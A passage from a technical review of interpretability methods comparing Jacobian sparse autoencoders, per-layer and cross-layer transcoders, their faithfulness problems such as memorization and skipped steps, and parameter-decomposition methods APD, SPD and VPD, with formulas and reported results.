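Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, drop the assumption that there is no superposition. They train two TopK SAEs together, one on an MLP's input x and one on its output y, and penalize the connections between their latents:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σ|Jᵢⱼ|

Jᵢⱼ is the derivative of output latent i with respect to input latent j, and k is the number of active latents in each SAE. The penalty pushes most of these derivatives towards zero, so that each output latent depends on only a few input latents. When λ = 0, the loss trains two ordinary SAEs.

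The full Jacobian would be far too large to compute. With 32,000 latents on each side and a batch of 1,000 tokens, it has about a trillion entries. But only k latents are active on each side, so at most k² entries per token can be nonzero, or 1,024 when k is 32. For a simple MLP these entries have a closed form:

J = E W₂ diag(φ′) W₁ D

D contains the decoder directions of the active input latents, E contains the encoder rows of the active output latents, W₁ and W₂ are the MLP's weights, and φ′ is the slope of each neuron's activation function.

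Training a pair on Pythia-70M took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for one ordinary SAE. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026), which proposes a similar penalty for large models, cites this work as estimating that the penalty makes training about twice as slow. But most of the extra time goes into training a second SAE. Two ordinary SAEs would take 66 minutes, so the penalty itself adds about 9%.

On Pythia-410M, a moderate penalty made the Jacobian much sparser, and the SAEs preserved the model's predictions only slightly less well. Automated interpretability scores were about the same as for ordinary SAEs. Stronger penalties did more damage, almost all of it in the output SAE, for reasons Farnik and colleagues do not know.

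They also repeated the experiment on a model with randomized weights. Jacobian sparsity distinguished the trained model from the random one, which average interpretability scores had failed to do. It was higher in the trained model even with ordinary SAEs, and the penalty increased it by a larger factor in the trained model. This suggests that the method finds some structure that the model learned in training.

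The objective covers only one MLP at a time, and its closed form applies to the simple MLPs of GPT-2 and Pythia, not to the gated ones in most recent models, though Farnik and colleagues expect the extension to be easy. The loss also has no term for later layers, so in the earlier example a pair of SAEs could find a perfectly sparse connection from a to p, even though the network discards p. LIB's recursion would have removed p.

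### Are sparser connections simpler at the output?

Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, tested whether sparser Jacobians make circuits simpler when simplicity is measured at the model's output. They removed connections between two SAEs in order of importance and measured how quickly the output KL rose. A lower total KL means fewer connections are enough to preserve the output.

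In a four-layer toy model with 216,000 parameters, Jacobian SAEs scored only 8.5% better than TopK SAEs overall. They were 24% and 10% better at the two middle layers but 14% worse at the last. At the first layer, their score was about seven times as high as TopK's, but both scores were small, and Fillingham and colleagues suspect poor tuning. The researchers could not train Jacobian SAEs effectively across whole transformer blocks, which include attention.

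An alternative, the Staircase SAE, lets each layer reuse the latents of earlier layers. Across whole transformer blocks, it scored 63% better than TopK relative to the number of possible connections, but 29% worse in absolute terms. Having more latents can be enough to make the relative score look good, so the advantage is hard to judge.

### Derivatives and the TopK rule

A derivative describes only small changes, but researchers usually want to know what happens when they switch a latent off. Farnik and colleagues tested whether the Jacobian also predicts larger changes by subtracting 1 from input latents, whose median strength was 2.5. In 97.7% of pairs, the output latent changed by almost exactly the amount the Jacobian predicted.

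The exceptions may matter more than you would expect from their number. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied five public pairs of ordinary TopK SAEs at adjacent layers. Switching off one latent changed which latents were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the latents that entered or left the active set accounted for roughly three quarters or more of the total squared change. The two findings are compatible because, with 32 active output latents, an exception rate of 2.3% is about 0.7 latents per intervention, and one latent dropping to zero can outweigh small changes in all the others.

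The usual first-order prediction keeps the original set of active latents. On Pythia-70M, its median error was 74% of the size of the true change in the next layer's latents. Li reapplied the TopK rule after adding the predicted changes, which lowered the error to 12%.

The improved prediction of the next layer was worse at predicting the output. Li inserted both sets of predicted latents into the model and measured its preference between singular and plural verb forms. The average error was 0.285 logits with the improved prediction, 0.146 with the original one, and 0.237 when predicting no change at all. When one latent replaces another, the SAE's reconstruction changes more than the activation does. In the real model, a change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess. Li's test held that error fixed, as circuit studies with error nodes do, so the excess was not cancelled. The result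 covers one task on one small model.

The leftover error also makes chained one-layer predictions inaccurate. When Li predicted latents two layers ahead by going through the SAE at the layer between, the error was 88% with the original method and nearly 100% with the improved one. A single derivative through both layers, without the SAE in the middle, had an error of 5%. LIB's recursion avoids this problem because its features retain nearly the whole activation.

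### Training backwards from the output

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, combine sparse dictionaries with a backward order like LIB's. Each layer gets a transcoder that encodes the activation into latents and predicts the next layer's activation. Training has two phases:

1. All transcoders learn to predict the next layer's activation with 64 active latents, except the last one, which learns to match the model's output under KL.
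2. The number of active latents falls to 32, and training proceeds from the last layer to the first. The last transcoder again trains on KL. Every other transcoder's prediction goes through the next layer's encoder, and the loss is the squared difference between the resulting latents and the ones the true activation produces. The next layer's transcoder stays frozen.

Later layers can influence which features earlier layers learn, because the loss doesn't penalize errors that leave the next layer's latents unchanged. If those latents don't represent p, the loss doesn't train the preceding transcoder to predict it. However, the first phase trains on plain reconstruction and may create latents for p before the second phase begins. Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter limit on active latents doesn't guarantee that the discarded features were irrelevant to the output.

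Across eight models with up to about 2 billion parameters, output KL averaged 0.048, compared with 0.052 for end-to-end SAEs. Training took about 1.5 times as long as for an ordinary SAE and well under half as long as end-to-end training. When the team adjusted steering so that every method changed the output by the same amount, these latents had the largest effect on sentiment or truthfulness in 15 of 16 comparisons with seven other methods.

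Each latent also connected to a more concentrated set of latents in the next layer, but the loss rewards something close to this, so the concentration is weak evidence that the connections reflect the model's own computation. With one layer replaced at a time, the KL advantage was small, and end-to-end SAEs did better on one of the eight models. With all the transcoders inserted at once, the method damaged the model's predictions less than ordinary transcoders did.

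## Replacing a layer's computation with a sparse substitute

An SAE describes what an activation contains, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder predicts the output of a component, usually an MLP, from its input, so its latents stand in for the component's computation. With a transcoder for every MLP, researchers can build a simplified version of the whole model and trace which latents led to an answer. They usually train each transcoder to match its MLP's output, with a loss that doesn't include the model's final prediction. A transcoder can match that output exactly and still compute it differently from the MLP.

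### Transcoders and skip transcoders

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed the method for tracing circuits. Their transcoder has the same encoder (W and b) and decoder (D and d) as a standard SAE, but a different target:

loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖c‖₁

As before, c holds the latents' strengths. The encoder reads the MLP's input x, and the decoder's output ŷ has to match the MLP's true output y. The advantage of a transcoder over an SAE is that it removes the MLP's neurons from the path between latents. An SAE latent before an MLP affects a latent after it through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the strength of the connection changes with the text. With a transcoder, the direct contribution of latent i to a latent j in a later layer, at the same token, is cᵢ(dᵢ · wⱼ), where dᵢ is the direction latent i writes, wⱼ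 is the direction latent j reads, and only cᵢ depends on the text.

Dunefsky and colleagues used the fixed part to interpret latents without reading any of the text that activates them. In one case they traced a GPT-2 Small latent back to latents for semicolons, opening parentheses, surnames and years. They guessed that it fires on semicolons inside citations, then read the activating text and found that they were right.

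Transcoders matched or beat SAEs in one comparison of sparsity against the model's loss, though the learning rate had been tuned only for transcoders. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) reports a less favorable result for plain transcoders. On Pythia-160M with 64 active latents, inserting an SAE raised the model's loss by 0.79%, while a transcoder raised it by 1.46%. The SAE's task is easier because its input is the same MLP output it has to reproduce.

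Their remedy is the skip transcoder, which adds a learned matrix S from input to output:

ŷ = D·TopK(Wx + b) + Sx + d

A plain transcoder with 64 active latents can respond to small changes in its input along at most 64 directions, while an MLP usually responds along many more. The matrix S handles the linear part of that response without using any latents. It cut the loss increase on Pythia-160M to 0.59%. On Gemma-2-2B the increase was 0.53%, compared with 1.60% for an SAE. The latents also scored higher than SAE latents on automated interpretability. However, some of the computation runs through a dense matrix that Paulo and colleagues did not interpret.

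### Cross-layer transcoders

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has latents at every layer, and each latent can write to the MLP output at its own layer and at all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, made it the basis of Anthropic's method for tracing how a model reaches an answer. The reconstruction at layer k adds up what all the latents up to that layer write to it:

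ŷₖ = Σⱼ Dⱼₖcⱼ, with j running from 1 to k

loss = Σₖ ‖yₖ − ŷₖ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(γ‖Dᵢ‖cᵢ)

The second sum runs over all latents. ‖Dᵢ‖ is the norm of latent i's decoder vectors for all layers, concatenated into one vector, and γ is a constant. Because tanh rises from zero and then levels off at one, the penalty approximates the number of active latents.

"Cross-layer" describes where the latents write. The loss is still a sum of reconstruction errors, one for each layer's MLP output, so training is as local as for an ordinary SAE. Training also does not include the output-based fine-tuning described earlier.

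Ameisen and colleagues introduced the extra decoders to reduce the repetition of latents across layers. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a piece of information becomes relatively weaker unless later layers amplify it. Per-layer transcoders then need a near-copy of the same latent at each layer, while a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can use one latent that writes to all of them.

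### The replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues replace every MLP with the CLT's reconstruction and call the result the replacement model. Attention runs as usual. Errors can compound from layer to layer, as they can when several SAEs are inserted at once.

Their largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. This test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure is a poor estimate of agreement on ordinary text. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add that the prompts were short and resembled the training data, and that softer measures such as KL might give a different result.

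Agreement depends a lot on the setting. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a transcoder-based replacement of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, on the prompts used in its own circuit analysis. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that in image models, both CLTs and per-layer transcoders substituted well for the late layers, but performance fell when they replaced all layers at all positions.

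### The local replacement model

A 50% match is too low for explaining individual answers, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They make three changes:

- They add the CLT's error back at every layer and token, as a constant.
- They fix the attention patterns at the values from the original model's run.
- They fix the denominators that the model uses to normalize the residual stream.

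Every activation and logit now matches the original exactly. The match is guaranteed by construction, as it is when error nodes are added to an SAE circuit, so it isn't evidence that the latents are right. Ameisen and colleagues compare the resulting model to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate only near one point.

The benefit is that the latents' thresholds are the only nonlinearity left, so a latent's input is a sum of contributions from earlier latents, tokens and errors. These contributions form the edges of an attribution graph. Even short prompts can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behavior explained by about 20%.

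Because the attention patterns are held fixed, the graph doesn't explain why the model attends to particular tokens. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but can't show why the model attended to it. On a multiple-choice question, the graph traced the answer to the letter of the correct option but omitted how the model had recognized that option as correct.

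Perturbations are a better test of whether the mechanisms match. Ameisen and colleagues changed latents in both the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Agreement got much worse over further layers, particularly in the size of the effects.

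In another test, the team switched off each latent on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later latents with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72. Some of this agreement is guaranteed, because when attention is fixed, the direct effect of one latent on another follows from fixed weights. Only the indirect effects, where latent A changes B and B then changes C, really test the graph. To change the model's answer, the team often had to set a latent to a negative multiple of its original value, because setting it to zero did too little. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

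### Shorter graphs

The main argument for CLTs is that their graphs are easier to read. Ameisen and colleagues compared them with per-layer transcoders that had the same total number of latents. They give these scores for individual example prompts:

| Measure | Example prompt | CLT | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length from input to output | Capital-city analogy | 2.3 | 3.7 |
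| Replacement score | "Examiner interviews are available via" | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | Same | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens rather than to an error. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to each important node comes from something other than an error. Cross-layer transcoders also scored higher on average over a larger set of prompts.

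The replacement score is closer to what a researcher wants from a CLT than reconstruction error is. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, tried training on it and found the results unstable and noisy. Their open-source training library uses reconstruction error as a proxy.

McDougall and colleagues found the same advantage with Google's Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries. They ranked latents by influence and counted how many it took to reach a given share of the total influence. CLTs needed fewer latents than per-layer transcoders, and adding a skip matrix reduced the number for both. The curves they published come from one prompt, an acronym task in Gemma 3 1B.

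It is harder to tell whether the shorter graph is also correct. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer transcoder graph showed a seven-step chain consisting only of Copenhagen latents, which the CLT collapsed, as intended, into latents at layer 1. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, after which the two groups reinforced each other. The CLT graph did not show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way, the CLT is unfaithful here.

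Their perturbation tests did not show CLTs to be less faithful than per-layer transcoders. Both were about equally accurate on the direction of the effects. Per-layer transcoders had smaller errors one layer after the change, but in the largest dictionaries their errors then grew slightly faster. According to Neuronpedia, replications of circuit tracing on open models have reproduced many of the original findings, and the first public library for circuit tracing started with per-layer transcoders.

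### A memorized data point

A single-layer transcoder can already be unfaithful. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows this with a network that takes the absolute value of each input coordinate. It needs two neurons per coordinate:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learns almost exactly these neurons. Olah then repeated one data point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), in the training data. The network processes p like any other input, but the transcoder learned a latent that fires on p and outputs p. Repeating p in 5% of the data was enough to produce this latent.

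The sparsity penalty explains the memorization, because handling p coordinate by coordinate takes three active latents and a memorized answer takes only one. Olah found that memorization depended on the product of how often p appears and how strongly the loss rewards sparsity. The latents for the three coordinates also shifted so that they no longer fired on p.

Reconstruction error at p can't reveal the problem, but derivatives can. Suppose the memorizing latent is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes its value to all three outputs. At p it gives 1, 1, 1, which is correct. Now raise x₁ slightly. In the network only y₁ rises, while in the transcoder all three outputs do. For the first three coordinates, the two Jacobians are:

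| | Network | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| y₂ | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| y₃ | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

A single latent cannot fix this with any choice of weights, because it always gives a rank-one matrix and the correct matrix has rank three.

Olah therefore added the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the loss, which he calls Jacobian matching. Computing full Jacobians would take too much compute, so the method multiplies both by a random vector v and compares the results:

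‖J_MLP − J_T‖² = E‖J_MLP v − J_T v‖²

This holds when the entries of v are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. In the toy model, the extra term removed the memorizing latent, though some coordinate latents stayed slightly rotated. Jacobian matching is still a layer-local objective, because it compares how the two versions of one MLP respond to small changes in input and doesn't use the full model's output.

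Matching the Jacobian may not work as well on a language model. A transcoder can improve its match artificially by learning latents with large weights and very negative biases, which are barely active but have steep slopes. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that it shares with other features, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value for that feature and nine small ones that are side effects of the sharing. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian perfectly would copy the side effects too. Olah calls the note very preliminary, and it includes no experiments on language models.

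### A skipped step

A CLT can fail in a way that per-layer transcoders can't, because it can compute a later layer's output without using what the layers in between computed. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper co-written by Georg Lange, demonstrates this on a small network with hand-set weights. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) for inputs of +1 or −1, where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. It does so in two steps:

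1. The first layer computes e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1) and h = ReLU(d − c − 1). One of e and f equals 1 when a and b differ, and one of g and h equals 1 when c and d differ.
2. The second layer computes i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only when both pairs differ.

The CLT reconstructed both layers perfectly on all 16 inputs, but its second-layer latents never fired. Eight first-layer latents did all the reconstruction. Four of them each recognized one of the four inputs for which the answer is true and wrote that answer directly into the second layer. The other four detected when a pair was equal. An attribution graph built from this CLT would show the answer coming directly from the inputs, but in the real network the answer disappears if the second layer can't read e, f, g and h.

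A simplified version of the shortcut shows how it can reduce the sparsity penalty. The latent ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) equals 1 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other fifteen. Twelve such latents can cover the twelve inputs for which the network computes a nonzero value. Each one writes the correct values of e, f, g and h, and in a CLT it can write i as well.

| Solution | Average number of active latents |
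|---|---|
| The network's own two steps | 1.25 |
| Lookup table for the first layer, second step kept | 1.00 |
| Lookup table that also writes the second layer's output | 0.75 |

Only the last solution needs cross-layer decoders. The middle solution is another example of Olah's memorization problem, and a per-layer transcoder could have the same problem. The trained CLT had about two active latents per input, but the researchers standardized the activations and tuned the penalty to reach that number, so it can't be compared with the numbers in the table.

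### Why extra decoders are almost free

In larger models, the same incentive comes from how little a CLT penalizes a latent for writing to many layers. A TopK CLT counts only active latents, so additional decoders add no penalty. Anthropic's penalty depends on the joint length of a latent's decoders. A latent that writes equally strongly to nine layers has √9 = 3 times the joint length of a latent that writes to one, whereas nine separate latents would have 9 times the length in total. The tanh reduces the added penalty further, since a latent that is already strongly active has a penalty close to the maximum of λ and can write to more layers with almost no increase.

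The team's preferred remedy, which they had not tested, is to add up the decoder lengths layer by layer, so that writing to nine layers counts as 9. Someone who had tried this while training CLTs for Qwen 3 replied that it barely changed how active latents were distributed across layers. The tanh could be the reason, because if the sum is inside it, the penalty on each latent can't exceed λ, however many layers the latent writes to.

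### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma

If this incentive matters in language models, CLTs should concentrate their active latents in early layers. The team trained a CLT on GPT-2 Small, using 10,000 latents per layer and 100 million tokens. The first layer's L0 was much higher than that of later layers, often more than three times as high. Per-layer transcoders had a roughly flat L0, even when the team trained them jointly on a loss summed over all layers, so the pattern probably doesn't come from the activations themselves.

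On Gemma-2-2B, the team used existing dictionaries to measure how much each layer's latents contributed to the top prediction. With per-layer transcoders, the cumulative share of the contribution grew about evenly with depth. With a CLT, nearly all of it came from the first two layers. The test used 60 prompts according to the text, split equally among memorized passages, hand-written prompts and sentences from the internet, but 45 according to the figure caption, and the write-up doesn't explain the difference. The transcoders and the CLT also came from different developers, so other differences in training might contribute to the result.

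A CLT that worked exactly as intended would also shift activity to early layers, so neither result proves that the CLTs skip steps. If a feature appears at layer 1 and the model only amplifies it afterwards, the CLT should represent it once, at layer 1, and later layers should need fewer latents. The experiments don't distinguish this case from one in which the CLT bypasses a real intermediate step. A latent with decoders at many layers is also not strong evidence of a feature that spans those layers. *fmxcoders* studied crosscoders, which reconstruct several layers' activations from one shared set of latents. The crosscoders' decoder weights were spread evenly over the layers, but only one or two layers, on average, determined when a latent fired.

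The team's most concrete example is the MIT software license, which Gemma-2-2B has memorized. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" the model predicts "sell". Using per-layer transcoders, the team found two groups of latents working together, one promoting forms of "sell" and another promoting present-tense verbs in lists. The second group also fired outside the license, at the expected position in 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and in none of 20 controls. Suppressing it changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and the results were similar for a made-up license.

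The CLT graph had no counterpart to the verb latents. Most of its connections went straight back to the first two layers, which makes the prediction look like pure recall. The per-layer graph suggests that ordinary grammar stays active and memorization adds a correction on top. The steering results favor the second explanation, since the model responds to the verb latents' directions as expected. This evidence is not conclusive, because a model can respond to a direction it did not use for the original answer. The team accepts that the CLT could be right in this case and that the intermediate structure could be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

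### Objections to the example

One reader of the work pointed out that a single layer is enough to solve the XOR task, and asked whether it matters that the CLT uses only one. Lange answered that a CLT is meant to show how the original model solved the task, and that this model used two steps. Another objection was that the CLT had simply missed a middle-layer feature in the license example. Lange replied that this was the point, because the sparsity loss encourages such omissions.

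Another reader wanted to see inputs on which the CLT and the network give different answers, and cared about unfaithfulness only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar data. The lookup table from the simplified example fails in this way. For a = b = 1, c = 3 and d = −3, the network outputs 4 and the table outputs 6. Lange liked the idea of such a test but considered faithfulness the stronger requirement, since two models could both multiply every pair of numbers correctly while using different methods.

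The two positions have different practical consequences. Differences that never show up in any output don't matter for predicting a model's behavior, but they do matter for finding out whether the model works out an answer or recalls it, because that question is about the intermediate steps.

### When matching every layer protects the mechanism

Ameisen and colleagues hoped that training on each layer's activations, instead of only the final output, would keep the substitute close to the original mechanism. Olah's argument for this is that if two sorting algorithms have to hold the same contents in memory after every operation, they are probably the same algorithm. Without such targets, jointly trained transcoders can learn to compensate for one another's errors, as the ones Bushnaq's team studied did.

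The argument assumes that each state is computed from the one before it. Per-layer transcoders satisfy this assumption, because the transcoder at layer 10 can use only what reaches layer 10. They can still misrepresent what happens inside a layer, as in the absolute-value model. A CLT has to match the state after every layer but doesn't have to use those states, since a latent at layer 1 can supply part of layer 10's output directly. In the XOR network, the CLT matched the intermediate values exactly but did not use them to compute its output.

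The shorter graphs are worth this risk when a researcher wants to find candidate mechanisms and will test them in the original model. They are also reasonable for finding which parts of a prompt influenced an answer. They are poor evidence that a model did not take some intermediate step, because a CLT may leave out a step that the model takes.

One way to check that last case is to build a graph with per-layer transcoders for the same prompt and look for latents that the CLT lacks. Another, which the XOR paper recommends, is to stop the suspected intermediate result from passing between two layers of the original model. The behavior should persist if the later layers only amplify a feature and break if they transform it into something new.

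### The cost of writing to every later layer

A CLT for a model with L layers has L encoders, but it needs a decoder for every pair of an earlier and a later layer, plus one from each layer to itself. That makes L(L + 1)/2 decoders. If the residual stream has d dimensions and each layer has e·d latents, Barez and colleagues give the total number of parameters, ignoring biases, as:

N = ½ed²(L² + 3L)

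Per-layer transcoders with the same number of latents have 2ed²L parameters, so the CLT is (L + 3)/4 times as large, which is about 5 times for a model with 16 layers and about 21 times for one with 80.

Draye and colleagues trained a CLT with 65,536 latents per layer for Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. By the formula, the CLT has about 20 billion parameters, compared with roughly 1 billion in the model it describes. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. For Gemma 2 9B, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 5 million latents on 3 billion tokens would take about 3,800 GPU hours.

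Sparsity can reduce the compute, because only the decoders of active latents have to run. McDougall and colleagues report that specialized code that exploits this makes the effective compute grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The number of parameters still grows with the square of the number of layers, so they split the decoders across many devices. They also started each CLT from trained single-layer transcoders to save time. Even so, Gemma Scope 2 has CLTs only for Gemma 3 models with up to 1 billion parameters, while its single-layer transcoders cover every size.

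A larger dictionary could still be worthwhile if it explains the same behavior with fewer latents. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with the same training compute, CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and about as well on others.

Limiting how many layers each latent can write to would reduce both the number of decoders and the number of steps a latent can skip. If each latent could write to only five layers, an 80-layer model would need at most 400 decoders instead of 3,240. A latent could still skip steps within its five layers, but it could no longer carry an answer directly from the first layer to the last. The XOR paper proposes this limit but does not test it.

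## Decomposing weights under layer-wise and output losses

Parameter decomposition splits a model's own weights into components that add up to the original weights. It chooses these components so that the model needs only a few of them on any given input. A transcoder, by contrast, imitates part of the model with a new network. To decide which components an input needs, the main parameter decomposition methods use an objective that relies almost entirely on the model's final output.

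### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It treats all of a model's weights as one long vector θ and learns components P₁, P₂ and so on, each as long as θ. Training uses three losses:

- The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between θ and the sum of all the components.
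- The minimality loss runs the model on the sum of only the k most important components for the current input, and measures how far the final output moves from the original.
- The simplicity loss adds up |λ|^p over the singular values λ of the active components' weight matrices, with p between 0 and 1. It favors components that use few directions in few layers.

The importance of a component comes from gradients:

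A_c(x) = √( (1/n) Σₒ (∇fₒ · P_c)² )

Here fₒ is one of the model's n outputs, and the gradient is with respect to the weights. Each term is a first-order estimate of how much that output would change if the component were removed.

In some experiments, the team also trained some hidden activations to match those of the original network, because the components could otherwise produce the right output through different computations.

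APD is practical only for toy models. Every component is as large as the model, so in the worst case memory grows with the square of the number of weights. Computing the importance scores also takes one backward pass per output value, so a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need about 50,000 passes.

### Random masks instead of gradients

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) dropped both the full-size components and the gradient scores. Its method, SPD, approximates each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one components, W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ. Each component projects its input onto v_c and outputs a multiple of u_c. A matrix can have more components than rows or columns, so SPD can separate computations that overlap in superposition.

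For each component, a very small network predicts a causal importance g_c between 0 and 1 on the current input. SPD then multiplies the component by a random mask:

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c)·r_c, with r_c uniform between 0 and 1

A component with importance 1 always stays fully on. One with importance 0 can end up anywhere between off and fully on, and the output should be the same wherever it lands. The full loss is:

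loss = weight error + β₁·D(all matrices masked) + β₂·D(one matrix masked) + β₃·Σ|g_c|^p

D compares the masked model's final output with the original's. The β₂ term averages over the matrices, masking one at a time and leaving the others at their original weights. Although the paper calls this term "layerwise", it is an end-to-end objective in the sense used here, because only the masking is confined to a layer and D still compares final outputs. The team added the term because masking everything at once gives a noisy training signal.

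The table also includes VPD, a 2026 successor for language models.

| Method | Loss term | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| APD | Faithfulness | Weights |
| APD | Minimality | Final outputs, and sometimes some hidden activations |
| SPD | Faithfulness | Weights |
| SPD | Stochastic reconstruction | Final outputs, with all matrices masked |
| SPD | Layer-wise reconstruction | Final outputs, with one matrix masked at a time |
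| VPD | Weight penalty | Weights |
| VPD | Stochastic and adversarial reconstruction | Final outputs, with random sets of matrices masked |

The remaining terms only penalize complexity or importance, so APD's optional activation matching is the only layer-local comparison of activations in the three methods.

Without the output terms, SPD could set every importance to zero without penalty. The weight term is needed because the components could otherwise form a different network that happens to give the same outputs.

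Requiring the components to sum to the original weights θ and testing the output are not enough, even together, if the output test covers only one combination of components. Braun and colleagues describe a set of specialist networks, each good at one task and unrelated to how the original model works, plus a final component that makes the sum exactly θ. One specialist is enough for each input, but mixing in parts of the others would ruin the output. SPD's random masks are meant to detect this.

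### Two components that cancel

Suppose a layer copies three inputs, a, b and c, and the model's output is c + a − b. Components A, B and C copy a, b and c respectively. When a = b = 1 and c = 2, the contributions of A and B cancel, so the output is 2.

| Components kept | Squared error at the layer | Squared error at the output |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 |
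| B and C | 1 | 1 |

A local loss would mark A and B as necessary for the input, because the layer's activations are wrong without them. An output loss would mark neither as necessary if it were computed only with both removed. This would happen in APD with k = 1. The gradient scores for A, B and C are 1, 1 and 2, so APD keeps only C, gets the right output and never runs the model with just one of A and B removed.

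SPD masks A and B independently, so the output is 2 + m_A − m_B. If both importances are 0, the expected squared error is 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6, and it reaches zero only when both are 1. With p = 1 and a weight of 1 on this error, the best importance for each is 1 − 6β₃ if β₃ is below 1/6. With a small penalty, SPD therefore treats A and B as important, as the local loss does, but only because removing one without the other changes the output.

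SPD can also choose different components. Let P read (a + b)/2 and write it equally to the first two coordinates, and let Q read (a − b)/2 and write it with opposite signs. P and Q add up to the same weights as A and B. P never affects the output, and Q is zero whenever a = b, so on this input SPD can mask both freely without changing the output. The local loss would still require P, since P supplies both activations that cancel. This split works so neatly because everything after the layer is linear.

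### Toy models with known answers

The main test was a small network that compresses sparse inputs through a narrow layer and reconstructs them as x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Each column of W matters only when its input is present, so the correct components are the columns. Standard matrix factorizations such as the singular value decomposition can't find them, because they give no more components than the matrix's rank, which is at most two for five columns in two dimensions.

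The table compares the columns with the best-matching components. A perfect result is 1 on both measures.

| Toy model | APD: cosine, length ratio | SPD: cosine, length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 dimensions | 0.998, 0.893 | 1.000, 0.993 |
| 40 inputs, 10 dimensions | 0.996, 0.935 | 1.000, 1.010 |
| 5 inputs, 2 dimensions, extra identity matrix | Failed | 1.000, 0.992 |
| 40 inputs, 10 dimensions, extra identity matrix | Failed | 1.000, 1.031 |

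APD found the right directions but made the components too small, probably because its simplicity loss penalizes their size. The extra identity matrix tests for needless splitting. The model uses the whole matrix on nearly every input, and SPD correctly found only as many components as the matrix has dimensions.

A harder network computes xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so the functions have to share neurons. Both methods found one component per function in the matrix that feeds the neurons. SPD started with 100 components there, so this version didn't test whether it could find the right number. Versions with the neurons spread over two and three layers did test this. SPD started with 400 and 500 components and settled on 100 and 102 for the input matrices. APD struggled with more than two layers, and SPD's results on these deeper networks depended on the random seed.

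APD split the matrix that reads from the neurons into about 100 parts, while SPD treated it as a single block of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right and attribute APD's result to a poor choice of k. They were unsure of the correct answer beforehand, so the experiment wasn't really a known-answer test for this matrix.

It is also unclear how much of APD's trouble came from its gradient scores. A wrong score activates the wrong component, and training then adapts that component to the role, so the mistake can reinforce itself. The SPD paper gives this as one of four likely reasons for APD's fragility, alongside the fixed k, but doesn't test them separately. The most direct sign of a problem was in the smallest model, where APD worked only when the scores came from the decomposed network instead of the original, a change that did not help in other settings.

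Random removal was first used to check APD. When the team randomly removed half of APD's components, while keeping those the input needed, the output usually changed little. The error was much larger for some inputs, because a few components also performed part of another component's function. SPD turned this kind of check into a training loss, at the suggestion of Stefan Heimersheim, one of APD's developers.

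### A small language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same 67-million-parameter model on which they compared transcoders. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), makes three main changes to SPD:

- For each token, it masks a random number of the model's 24 weight matrices. This covers masking one matrix and masking all of them, without a separate forward pass for each matrix.
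- An adversary uses gradient ascent to find the masks that damage the output most, within the limits set by the importances.
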